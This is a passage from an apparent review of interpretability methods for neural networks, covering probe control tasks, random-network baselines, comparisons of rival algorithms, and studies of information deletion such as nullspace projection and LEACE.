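| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags (%) | Trained GPT-2: random tags (%) | Untrained GPT-2: real tags (%) | Untrained GPT-2: random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
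| Non-linear probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On trained GPT-2, prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.80, compared with 24.43 for the non-linear probe and 40.81 for the linear one. By that standard, prompting learns the most on its own. But on untrained GPT-2, it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least.

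Li and colleagues resolved the contradiction by questioning the control task. All three methods did much worse on random tags when the activations came from the untrained network, so accuracy on that task doesn't reflect only the probe. The probe has to learn the random tags, because GPT-2 doesn't contain them, but it also has to recognise the words, and some networks make that easier than others.

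Selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation. Hewitt and Liang had already relied on this when they compared ELMo's layers, where the same probe learned random tags less accurately from one layer than from the other. Selectivity is most informative for comparing similar probes on the same activations. Prompting doesn't suit that comparison well, because the prefix can use all of GPT-2's layers to learn the random tags. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a trained prefix could also learn some of the real task.

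### Untrained networks as a baseline

Li and colleagues' second test keeps the real labels and changes the network. As Hewitt and Liang recount, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used this kind of baseline and found that untrained recurrent networks were almost as good as trained ones for part-of-speech tagging. The trained networks were clearly better only when the probes had less training data. Zhang and Bowman also probed for the identity of nearby words, which was easiest to recover from the untrained networks. They concluded that the trained networks' advantage in tagging came from linguistic information, not easier memorisation.

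These studies use "untrained" in different senses. The random layer in Hewitt and Liang's comparison received word vectors from the trained ELMo, and a linear probe reached 96.3% on it. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, and their linear probe reached only 38.84%. The two studies differ in other ways too, but the word vectors probably explain much of the gap, because a probe can hardly learn which words are nouns if the words are hard to recognise from the activations.

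*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the scan that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made very many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper collects similar reports about networks with random weights. Maps of the pixels that supposedly drive an image classifier's decision can look just as plausible when its weights are randomised. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features with only a few active at a time, find seemingly meaningful features in untrained transformers. Probes, searches for circuits and even algorithm tests can also succeed on random networks.

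The paper adds a demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the directions in which its activations varied most had a nominally significant correlation with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons would remove the correlations, but it would not help when a probe beats chance by a wide margin and does equally well on an untrained network.

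The proposed remedy is a significance test. Researchers generate B random networks with the same architecture and run the whole analysis on each. For a probe, they then count how many of the random networks give an accuracy at least as high as the trained network does. If that number is k, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so a result is significant at the usual 5% level only if the trained network scores higher than all 20.

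In one experiment, linear probes for sentiment easily beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on 20 random networks. To pass, a probe on trained BERT had to beat the probes on all 20 random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. Such a strict test can miss real differences, and the trained network's advantage on sentiment did grow in later layers, so BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Probes can also find sentiment in random networks because words such as "awful" reveal much of a review's sentiment, and enough of that information can survive random processing. A claim about training therefore depends on how much better probes do on the trained network than on random ones.

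What a comparison with a random network can show depends on which parts are randomised. In another experiment, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the language model Pythia-160m. The random versions kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, and the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers improved slightly on the embeddings, and by the end of the network they did much better than the random ones. If the embeddings had also been randomised, the trained layers would have seemed responsible for geographical information that was already in the trained embeddings.

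The paper also suggests random rotations of the activations, shuffled labels and partly trained networks as comparisons. Rotating the activations doesn't test an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same predictions. Shuffled labels are closer to a control task, but if the shuffle means a word no longer has a consistent label, a probe can't score well by memorizing each word's label, so the test won't reveal a probe's ability to memorize.

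### Controlling for position in a chain of thought

Random tags for words are a suitable control when researchers suspect that word identity is the shortcut. Studies where another shortcut is more likely need a different control. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) examines two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, that solved problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought.

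They saved the activation at each token of the chain. They then ran the model again on the same question with instructions to answer immediately, and inserted one of the saved activations just before it answered. They labelled that activation "recovering" if the answer was right and "failed" if it wasn't. For each of 25 tasks, they trained a linear probe to predict this label from the activation alone, and tested it on questions it hadn't trained on.

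Only 17% of the activations from Llama and 28% from Qwen were recovering, so a probe that always answered "failed" would have high accuracy. Mehrafarin and Konstas instead reported how often the probe gives a randomly chosen recovering activation a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. A probe with no information would do this 50% of the time. The average was 84% for Llama and 80% for Qwen.

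Activations from early in a chain are recovering more often than later ones. A probe could therefore score above 50% by working out how far along the chain an activation came from, without detecting anything about its usefulness. The study has two controls for this:

- The origin control gives every activation at the same position in the chain the same random label, while preserving the overall share of recovering labels. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying positions. This is the closest equivalent of a random tag for each word.
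- The within-position control takes the real labels of all activations at a given position and shuffles them among the questions. The fifth token, say, is still recovering as often as before, but no longer for the right questions. A probe can then do well only by learning the success rate of each position.

| Model | Real labels (%) | Origin control (%) | Within-position control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
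| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6 | 61.5 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.6 | 59.9 | 53.2 |

Predictions based only on the success rate at each position scored just a few points above chance, so the probes must have used something else as well. The within-position control tests this more directly than the origin control because it preserves the exact pattern that a probe might use. The origin control measures a more general ability to memorise labels by position. The real probe beat the within-position control on all 25 tasks in both models. But on one task, judging what caused an event, the result for Qwen was 52%, which is close to chance and slightly below the origin control.

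Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested each probe on the other tasks. The origin control is meaningless in that setting, because the random label for the fifth token on one task is unrelated to its label on another. The within-position control still works, and it scored close to 50% across tasks for both models.

### Selectivity and use

High selectivity makes a probe's accuracy better evidence that the information lies in the representation, because a probe that relied on rote learning would also have done well on the control task. Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report such controls as standard, and take high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong when another property predicts the same labels. For instance, if a probe identifies nouns partly by how common a word is, that information doesn't help it predict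 random tags, so its accuracy on the control task stays low and it looks selective.

Selectivity also does not show whether the network uses the information. In the four-bit network, linear probes on the first layer perfectly recover both B1, which the network uses, and D1, which it does not use. Both properties are true for half the inputs, so they can share a control task and have the same selectivity.

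Comparing the network with random networks would not separate B1 from D1 either. B1 compares the first two bits, and D1 compares the first and third. If the random weights for every input bit come from the same distribution, swapping the second and third bits turns one comparison into the other, so random networks are equally likely to reach any given score on B1 and D1.

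## Probing for the intermediate values of rival algorithms

The experiments so far probed for one property at a time, but an algorithm specifies the value of every intermediate variable at every step. If two algorithms for the same task produce different intermediate values, researchers can list each algorithm's values for many inputs, train a probe on each list, and compare the probes' scores.

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'*, did this with recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update their activation after each. They called a probe with this purpose a "diagnostic classifier".

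### A stack or a running total

The task was to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions made of whole numbers from −10 to 10, plus and minus signs, and brackets. The networks were trained on expressions with up to seven numbers, and a linear layer computed the answer from the final activation. The analysis focuses on the best of 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are recurrent networks in which learned gates control how much of the old activation is kept at each step. This network's activation had 15 entries.

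Hupkes and colleagues described two strategies that work from left to right. The recursive strategy evaluates each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, it stores the current result and the pending operator on a stack and starts again from zero. When the bracket closes, it combines the two results. The cumulative strategy adds or subtracts each number as soon as it arrives. It needs no stored results, but it has to track its "mode", meaning whether the minus signs so far make the next number count positively or negatively.

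For "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", the strategies hold these values:

| Latest words | Recursive: current result | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| five | 5 | 5 |
| minus (( | 0 | 5 |
| two | 2 | 3 |
| minus three | −1 | 6 |
| ) plus seven | 6 | −1 |
| ) | −1 | −1 |

After "three", the recursive strategy holds 2 − 3 = −1 and has stored the 5 for later. The cumulative strategy holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, because the minus sign before the brackets changes the one inside to a plus.

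Linear probes predicted the cumulative strategy's values much better than the recursive strategy's. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and expected values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. Squared, these correlations mean that the predictions account for about 90% and 27% of the variation. A probe for the mode was at least 98% accurate on expressions with up to five numbers and 93% accurate on those with nine.

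The probe for the running total did very well on left-branching expressions, such as ((5 − 2) + 3), but poorly on right-branching ones, such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))). Its success on left-branching expressions doesn't help distinguish the recursive strategy from the cumulative one, because both hold the same results there (5, 3 and 6 in the example). The probe did poorly on the expressions where the strategies differ. In the right-branching example, after reading each number in turn, the recursive strategy holds 5, 2, 3 and 10, and the cumulative one holds 5, 3, 6 and 13.

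This failure is also odd for a network running the cumulative strategy. In a fully right-branching expression, all the brackets close at the end, so the strategy never has to restore an earlier mode before reading another number. These should be its easiest cases, yet the GRU was much less accurate on them. The probe's estimates also changed smoothly from word to word, whereas the true running total stays constant until the next number. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU's strategy "roughly approximates" the cumulative one.

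### What the comparison supports

The low correlation for the recursive values is evidence that the network does not keep each bracket's result in a linearly decodable form. It is weaker evidence against the network encoding those results non-linearly. We should not expect a correlation of zero even if the recursive strategy is wrong, because the two lists of values agree on left-branching expressions and at the end of every expression.

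Hupkes and colleagues tested the cumulative strategy against only one alternative, so their evidence supports it only relative to that alternative. A third strategy could keep one total for the numbers to add and another for the numbers to subtract, and take the difference only at the end. After "three" in the example, it holds 8 and 2. A linear probe could subtract these and output 6, so it would score perfectly on the cumulative values even though the strategy never computes them along the way.

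Hupkes and colleagues took a probe's accurate predictions as evidence that the network computes the predicted information. Their result supports the claim that the running total can be read out from the GRU. Showing that the GRU uses the total would require changing it partway through an expression and checking the effect on the answer, which a later section covers.

### Rival algorithms at different depths

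A stronger design also predicts where in the network each value should appear. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current order. They compared four algorithms and worked out what linear probes at successive layers should find if the model used each one. One probe was for parity, meaning whether an odd or even number of two-object swaps would produce the current order.

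| Algorithm | How it works | Current order | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one rearrangement per layer | Accuracy rises in a straight line | Rises likewise, or stays at chance |
| Parallel | Combines everything in a fixed number of layers | Perfect after those layers | Perfect after those layers |
| Associative | Combines neighbours, then pairs, then fours | Accuracy doubles with each layer | Doubles likewise, or stays at chance |
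| Parity-associative | Finds parity first, then the rest associatively | Accuracy doubles with each layer | Perfect after a few layers |

In all the models, probe accuracy for the current order rose roughly exponentially with depth, which counts against the first two algorithms. The sequential algorithm was already unlikely for long sequences, because the main model, Pythia-160M, has only 12 layers. In some models, a probe could read parity from early layers, which fits the parity-associative algorithm. In others, it could read parity only at the last layer or not at all. Which kind of model emerged sometimes depended only on the order of the training data.

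Li, Guo and Andreas also copied activations from one run into another, and this sorted the models into the same two groups as the probes did. This agreement makes it less likely that the probes created the pattern. Even so, they described the predicted patterns as necessary but not sufficient for a model to run the corresponding algorithm.

### Do transformers learn by gradient descent?

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without changes to its weights. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) asked whether a transformer does this by running a standard learning algorithm inside its activations. Each prompt had its own weight vector w and contained inputs x with their outputs y = w·x. The transformer had to predict the output for another input.

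If the rows of X are the inputs and Y lists the outputs, the least-squares formula gives the weights directly:

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY.

Gradient descent reaches the same answer by repeated small corrections, where α is the step size:

w ← w + α(XᵀY − XᵀX w).

Iterative Newton's method instead improves an estimate M of the inverse of XᵀX, and multiplies it by XᵀY to get w:

M ← 2M − M XᵀX M.

Suppose the prompt has two examples, x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 4. Then XᵀX is 5, XᵀY is 10, and the formula gives w = 2 at once. With α = 0.1 for gradient descent and a first guess of M = 0.1 for Newton's method, the estimates of w are:

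| Method | First estimate | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Newton's method | 1 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes for two quantities, XᵀY and the least-squares weights. Non-linear probes did better than linear ones. They recovered XᵀY from about layer 7 of 16 and the weights from about layer 12, but neither from the input layer. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues also probed a transformer trained on prompts that all had the same w, so it had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes did significantly worse on this network, even with prompts where w varied. The probes on the main network were therefore not just computing the two quantities themselves from copies of the examples.

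These probes can't distinguish the learning algorithms, because all three methods use XᵀY and end near the same weights. Akyürek and colleagues chose quantities that they expected both gradient descent and the direct solution to compute, and they called this evidence preliminary. Comparing the models' predictions with those of each method gave some indication of which method fitted best. Models with eight or more layers closely matched least squares, while a one-layer model was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close.

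Other researchers argued more generally for gradient descent. Attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, multiplies activations together, and gradient descent on this task needs only multiplication and addition. One group showed how to choose weights so that a single simplified attention layer carries out one step of gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) still adopts the gradient-descent interpretation.

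*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether transformers' computation is closer to gradient descent or Newton's method. Fu and colleagues retrained the final readout for each layer to get a prediction from it, then compared these predictions with successive steps of both methods. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps, and some layers matched hundreds of gradient descent steps. This is evidence against ordinary gradient descent in their models, but they note later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimicked Newton's method.

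Two papers from 2026 found the direct formula in small transformers. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) reported that training mainly produced this calculation. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, then gave a more exact account for fitting a straight line. The prediction at a new point u is

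ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄),

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the examples, C is their covariance and V is the variance of the inputs. In Hagiwara's design, the first of two layers computes the averages and the second computes C and V. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, performs the division that attention can't. Hagiwara found this calculation in a trained transformer too, but had trained it to output the least-squares prediction, with a penalty that pushed many weights towards zero.

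These results come from transformers trained only on regression. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that even if some weights can run an algorithm, training on ordinary text may never produce them. They also pointed out that gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas the answers of LLaMA-7B, a language model, changed with the order of the examples in the prompt. This second argument rules out only methods that ignore order. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remained an open hypothesis.

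### Searching for the weights that compute a variable

An ordinary probe may do part of the computation itself, so Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, searched for neurons in the network that already compute the variable.

Circuit probing learns a mask that switches each neuron on or off in one part of a transformer layer at a time, while the layer's weights stay fixed. Training favours masks that make the part's outputs similar for inputs with the same value of the variable and dissimilar for inputs with different values, and it penalises the number of active neurons. To score the result, researchers randomly pick one example output for each value and assign every held-out input to the value whose example is nearest to its output. They can then switch off the neurons the mask left on and see how the full network's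 answers change.

Lepori and colleagues first tried this on a network that computes the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. The network could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply a + b by a − b. Circuit probing found a² and b², but not a + b or a − b. Linear and non-linear probes gave the same result, so this experiment showed no advantage for circuit probing.

A second network learned to compute a² + b, again with remainders. This does not require b², yet linear and non-linear probes recovered b² with 100% accuracy. A probe that can identify b can learn the square of each number. Circuit probing scored 54.9%, where chance is 50% because two different numbers usually share each square. If the neurons' outputs only identify b, they match the example for b² only when that example comes from the same number.

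The methods also gave different results for when a² appeared during training. Ordinary probes could decode it almost from the start. Circuit probing's accuracy rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, while the network became almost perfect on new inputs only at about epoch 17,500.

Switching off the neurons that the search selected for b² also ruined the network's answers, even though those neurons did not compute b², so the second step is hard to interpret when the first fails. Lepori and colleagues warn that a failed search can't establish that a computation is absent. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses learned masks for a different purpose, to find the smallest circuit that performs a task well. That search needs no hypothesis about variables, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the circuit computes.

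### Copies of the inputs

Studies of arithmetic in language models still use ordinary probes for intermediate values. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes for values such as the product 9 in "2 + 3 * 3". *The Shape of Addition* (2026) used linear probes to recover the sum of the digits in a column and the carry with more than 90% accuracy, and took this to mean that the model had "internally resolved" them.

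That conclusion needs more evidence, because a linear probe can also add. Suppose an activation contains only copies of two digits, a and b. The probe can give each possible sum s the score

s(a + b) − s²/2.

This expression is highest when s = a + b, and for any fixed s it is a weighted sum of the two digits plus a constant. A threshold on a + b, which is also a weighted sum of the digits, gives the carry. A linear probe can therefore decode both values before the network has added anything.

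*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that such copies are widespread. The study used ten versions of each word problem, differing in a single digit, and probed the last token of the prompt. Once the average activation of the ten versions was subtracted, a probe could identify the digit 79–88% of the time on average in three of four language models, and more often in the fourth. A standard probe, which is given one prompt at a time, identified it only 12–27% of the time with the same problems and at most 52% of the time with 45,000 training questions. A standard probe can therefore miss a digit that is present. Irrelevant numbers and colour words left similar traces.

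Shalev Merin therefore proposes stricter tests of whether a model computes a value. One compares the probe with a linear probe that receives only the input digits. This comparison is more informative for values such as the remainder of a + b on division by 5, which no linear probe can recover perfectly from separate copies of a and b. Another test uses pairs of problems that are identical except that one has a plus sign and the other a minus sign. If the model computes the required value, a + b should be more prominent in its activations for the plus problems, and a − b for the minus problems. The first version of this test failed on a value that the model certainly computed, so Shalev Merin replaced it and checked the new version on fresh cases.

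In the language model Ouro-1.4B, an unwritten intermediate sum narrowly passed these tests, but it accounted for less than 1% of the variation left after removing copies and other known quantities. It was unclear whether the model used this sum. Replacing the relevant part of the activation with its value from another problem changed the answer as predicted in 4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for a random part of the same activation.

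## Removing the information and watching the output

Control tasks and untrained networks could not separate B1 from D1 in the four-bit network, because linear probes read both equally well. Deleting each of them in turn does separate them. The usual way to delete a property uses the probe's own weights. Let w be the direction of the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one. The product h · w measures how far the activation h extends along w, and

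h′ = h − (h · w)w

takes that component away. The network then finishes its run from h′ instead of h. Researchers call this ablating the direction.

A probe for B1 adds h1 and h2, so w is 1/√2 for those two units and zero elsewhere. On input 0100, deleting this direction changes the first layer's activation from (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0). After the deletion, h1 and h2 add up to zero on every input, and the second layer uses only their sum. The network therefore always treats the first two bits as equal, and it gets 8 of the 16 inputs wrong. Deleting D1's direction from h5 and h6 changes no answers.

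In a trained network, information about one property may lie along many directions, and each direction may also carry information about other properties. A deletion can therefore miss some of the information it targets or remove information about other properties.

### Repeating the deletion

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed nullspace projection in *Null It Out* to remove information such as gender from word embeddings. They noted that after one direction is deleted, a new classifier can often find another that still predicts the property. So they fit a linear probe, delete its direction, and repeat this on what remains until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. If the property has several labels, each round deletes one direction per label.

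In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this method to find out which properties BERT relies on. They removed a property from the activation just before BERT's output layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right 94% of the time before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, since any large deletion may lower accuracy.

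| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion (%) | Word accuracy after deletion (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
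| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify where phrases start and end much more accurately than chance, but BERT predicted words slightly better without this information. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much deletion harmed word prediction, though six is a small sample for such a test.

Elazar and colleagues also hid the words that BERT had to predict. In this test, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags mainly reduced accuracy on grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" instead of "and", "of" and "a".

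A second control tests whether the deletion removed anything besides the property. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. In the first experiment, accuracy returned to 97% for the 12 part-of-speech tags, but only to 74% for grammatical relations. The deletion for grammatical relations removed 738 of the activation's 768 dimensions, and evidently much other information with them.

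### Deleting fewer directions

Later methods remove a property with much smaller changes. If the average activation is the same for every label, no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy than one that ignores the activation, so these methods only need to make the averages equal. For a yes-or-no property, mean projection does this by deleting the direction that joins the two averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one such deletion hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and disturbed the remaining information less.

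*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest change, in average squared distance, that achieves the same result. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains that, for a yes-or-no property, this method also removes at most one direction, after rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions. The guarantee covers cross-entropy and similar losses, but not accuracy. In the four-bit task, for example, the average input is the same whether B1 is 0 or 1, so neither method would delete anything from the raw bits, but a linear probe with the right threshold can recover B1 on 12 of the 16 inputs.

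*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. The table gives BERT's word accuracy in percent. The figures in brackets are its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions.

| Property | Nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
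| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

For two of the three properties, nullspace projection lowered accuracy less than random deletion did, so those drops are not evidence that BERT uses the property. The other two methods still lowered accuracy more than their random controls did, and new probes trained after the deletion scored close to what always guessing the most common label would score. These results support the original conclusion that BERT uses all three properties, but the effects are much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points instead of more than 80.

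The number of rounds that nullspace projection needs is also a poor measure of how many dimensions a network uses to represent a property. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) points out that the count can change when the same activations are described in different coordinates.

### Two studies of bracket matching

Two studies from 2026 deleted information from networks that process brackets and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about what deletion can show. In a balanced string such as `([{}])`, each closing bracket has to match the most recently opened bracket that is still open. The depth is the number of brackets currently open, which is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 after each character in this string.

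*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports on small transformers that predict the next symbol in such strings. The networks had two layers with one attention head each, and most had activations of 64 entries. The strings contained 20 to 40 types of bracket. The networks scored 98% or higher on the main measure, "long-distance accuracy", which covers closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

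Sharma and colleagues trained linear probes for depth and for the distance between two brackets in the tree that describes how the string is nested. In the main network, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with true depth and 0.35 with true distance, so neither was easy to read. Depth was more readable in four networks trained on harder versions of the task, where the probe accounted for 71–89% of the variation in depth.

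Deleting the depth direction had no effect on accuracy in those four networks. For distance, Sharma and colleagues deleted increasingly large sets of directions from the main network and compared them with random sets of the same size:

| Directions deleted | Loss of long-distance accuracy: distance directions | Loss: random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
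| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Sharma and colleagues also blocked single attention links. When one of these transformers predicts a closing bracket, its second layer directs almost all its attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered long-distance accuracy by 0.967, whereas blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014. They concluded that the networks depend on finding the matching bracket, and that depth and distance can be read from the networks but are not necessary.

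*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, June 2026) argues that deleting a probe's direction cannot support conclusions of this kind, because the information may remain in the activations. To check for this, Jiang trained a new probe on the activations after the deletion. The experiment covered five types of network and three tasks, with four training runs for each combination. The tasks were to give the current depth of a bracket string, the parity of a string of bits, and the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. In a transformer trained on depth, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000.

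*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. After the deletion of directions that carry the language of a text, the original classifier could no longer identify the language, but a new linear classifier could.

### Two copies of one bit

Jiang illustrates the problem with an activation that has two entries, both equal to the same bit y:

h = (y, y).

If the probe reads the first entry, deleting its direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe becomes useless, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second entry. The network's accuracy collapses if the rest of the network uses the first entry, and stays the same if it uses the second. Jiang concludes that neither a large drop in accuracy nor a near-zero one shows whether the network needed the information.

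The example depends on the probe using only one copy. A probe that gave equal weight to both entries would point along the diagonal, and deleting that direction would leave (0, 0). Mean projection would delete the same direction. A trained probe's direction usually differs from it, because training steers the probe away from directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons. For a yes-or-no property, the problem is therefore the use of the probe's direction, and deleting a better-chosen single direction can pass the refit check.

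A large drop in performance after a deletion is easier to interpret than a drop near zero. The network's later layers have fixed weights, so unlike a new probe, they can't adapt to what is left. If deleting a direction ruins the output and deleting comparable random directions doesn't, the later layers must have been using something along that direction, even if the same information survives elsewhere. If the output barely changes, the later layers may already have been using another copy of the information.

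Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, raised a related objection to earlier work that retrained a model after a deletion. They argued that an explanation of a network should be based on what it already uses, not what it could learn to use. They therefore checked deletions with separate probes trained only on unaltered activations. A score of 1 meant that these probes could no longer tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, and 0 was the lowest possible score. Nullspace projection scored only 0.33 at BERT's last layer. Part of the reason may be that the probes had not been trained on activations that lack this information, since no real sentence produces them. Switching singular and plural instead of deleting the distinction scored 1.00.

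### The corrected test

Jiang's remedy was nullspace projection, with random deletions of the same size as a control. He measured the relative drop, which is the accuracy lost divided by the network's original accuracy above chance. On a yes-or-no task, where chance is 50%, a fall from 100% to 52% is a relative drop of 0.96.

On the parity and rearrangement tasks, deleting one direction had caused a relative drop of at most 4.9%. Nullspace projection raised the drop to between 78% and 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network type. Random deletions of the same size caused a drop of at most 3.9%. By this measure, the information was essential, although deleting one direction had made it look irrelevant.

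There are reasons to be cautious about that contrast. An appendix to the same paper reports that deleting a single direction lowered accuracy on parity by 19% for one network type and 32% for another, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.9%. In seven of the ten combinations, some or all runs also reached the limit of 100 deleted directions, out of 128, before the probe fell to chance. The LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) trained on parity lost nearly all their accuracy while a new probe could still read parity 86% of the time. By Jiang's criterion, that drop doesn't show that the networks needed the information.

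Most of these deletions were also made after the last layer, and the deleted property was the answer the network had to give. Only a normalisation step and a linear output layer came afterwards. If no linear probe can read the answer at that point, a linear output layer will normally fail too. The large drops confirm that nullspace projection removes what it is supposed to, but they are little evidence of how the network found the answer.

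On the bracket task, the random control is itself destructive when it deletes 100 directions, so Jiang also compared deletions of 32 directions.

| Network | Relative drop, 32 directions | Random, 32 | Relative drop, 100 directions | Random, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Mamba | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| LSTM | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
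| GRU | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

With 32 directions deleted, the transformer and the two Mamba networks (which update a running state at each step) clearly depend on the directions that carry depth. The evidence is weaker for the LSTM and the GRU. The transformer result was less predictable than those on parity, because the deletion came after the first of four layers.

Jiang also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Deleting 256 of their 768 dimensions lowered their relative accuracy on parity by 0.71 and 0.89, respectively, while random deletions lowered it by less than 0.03. The layer where a probe was most accurate was not always the layer where deletion did the most harm. In Mamba-130M, the probe for depth was most accurate at the last layer, at 99%, but deleting the probe's direction lowered the model's accuracy by less than 1% there and by 46% four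 layers earlier.

### How far the criticism reaches the April study

Sharma and colleagues do not report refitting probes after their deletions, so depth may have survived in the activations, and the zero drop does not establish that their networks could do without it. Another of their results makes incomplete deletion more likely. A linear probe identified the type of the most recently opened bracket with perfect accuracy, and a network needs this information to close the bracket correctly. Yet deleting the probe's direction did much less damage than blocking the attention link. Since the output layer can only use what is in the final activation, enough information about the bracket type must have remained there to limit the damage.

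The June results do not show that the April networks use depth. Jiang trained his networks to output depth, so they could hardly succeed without it. Sharma and colleagues' networks had to output the next symbol. The type of a closing bracket depends on the opening bracket it matches, not on depth, so a network could get all the long-distance cases right without representing depth. The two studies also used different architectures and sizes.

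The place of the deletion also matters. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the output of the last layer, where a deletion comes too late to affect the search because attention has already found the matching bracket. When they instead removed the corresponding directions from the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, its attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They took this as a sign that the readable structure probably contributes to the search. They give no random control for this test, and it needs one because random deletions did so much damage elsewhere in the same networks.

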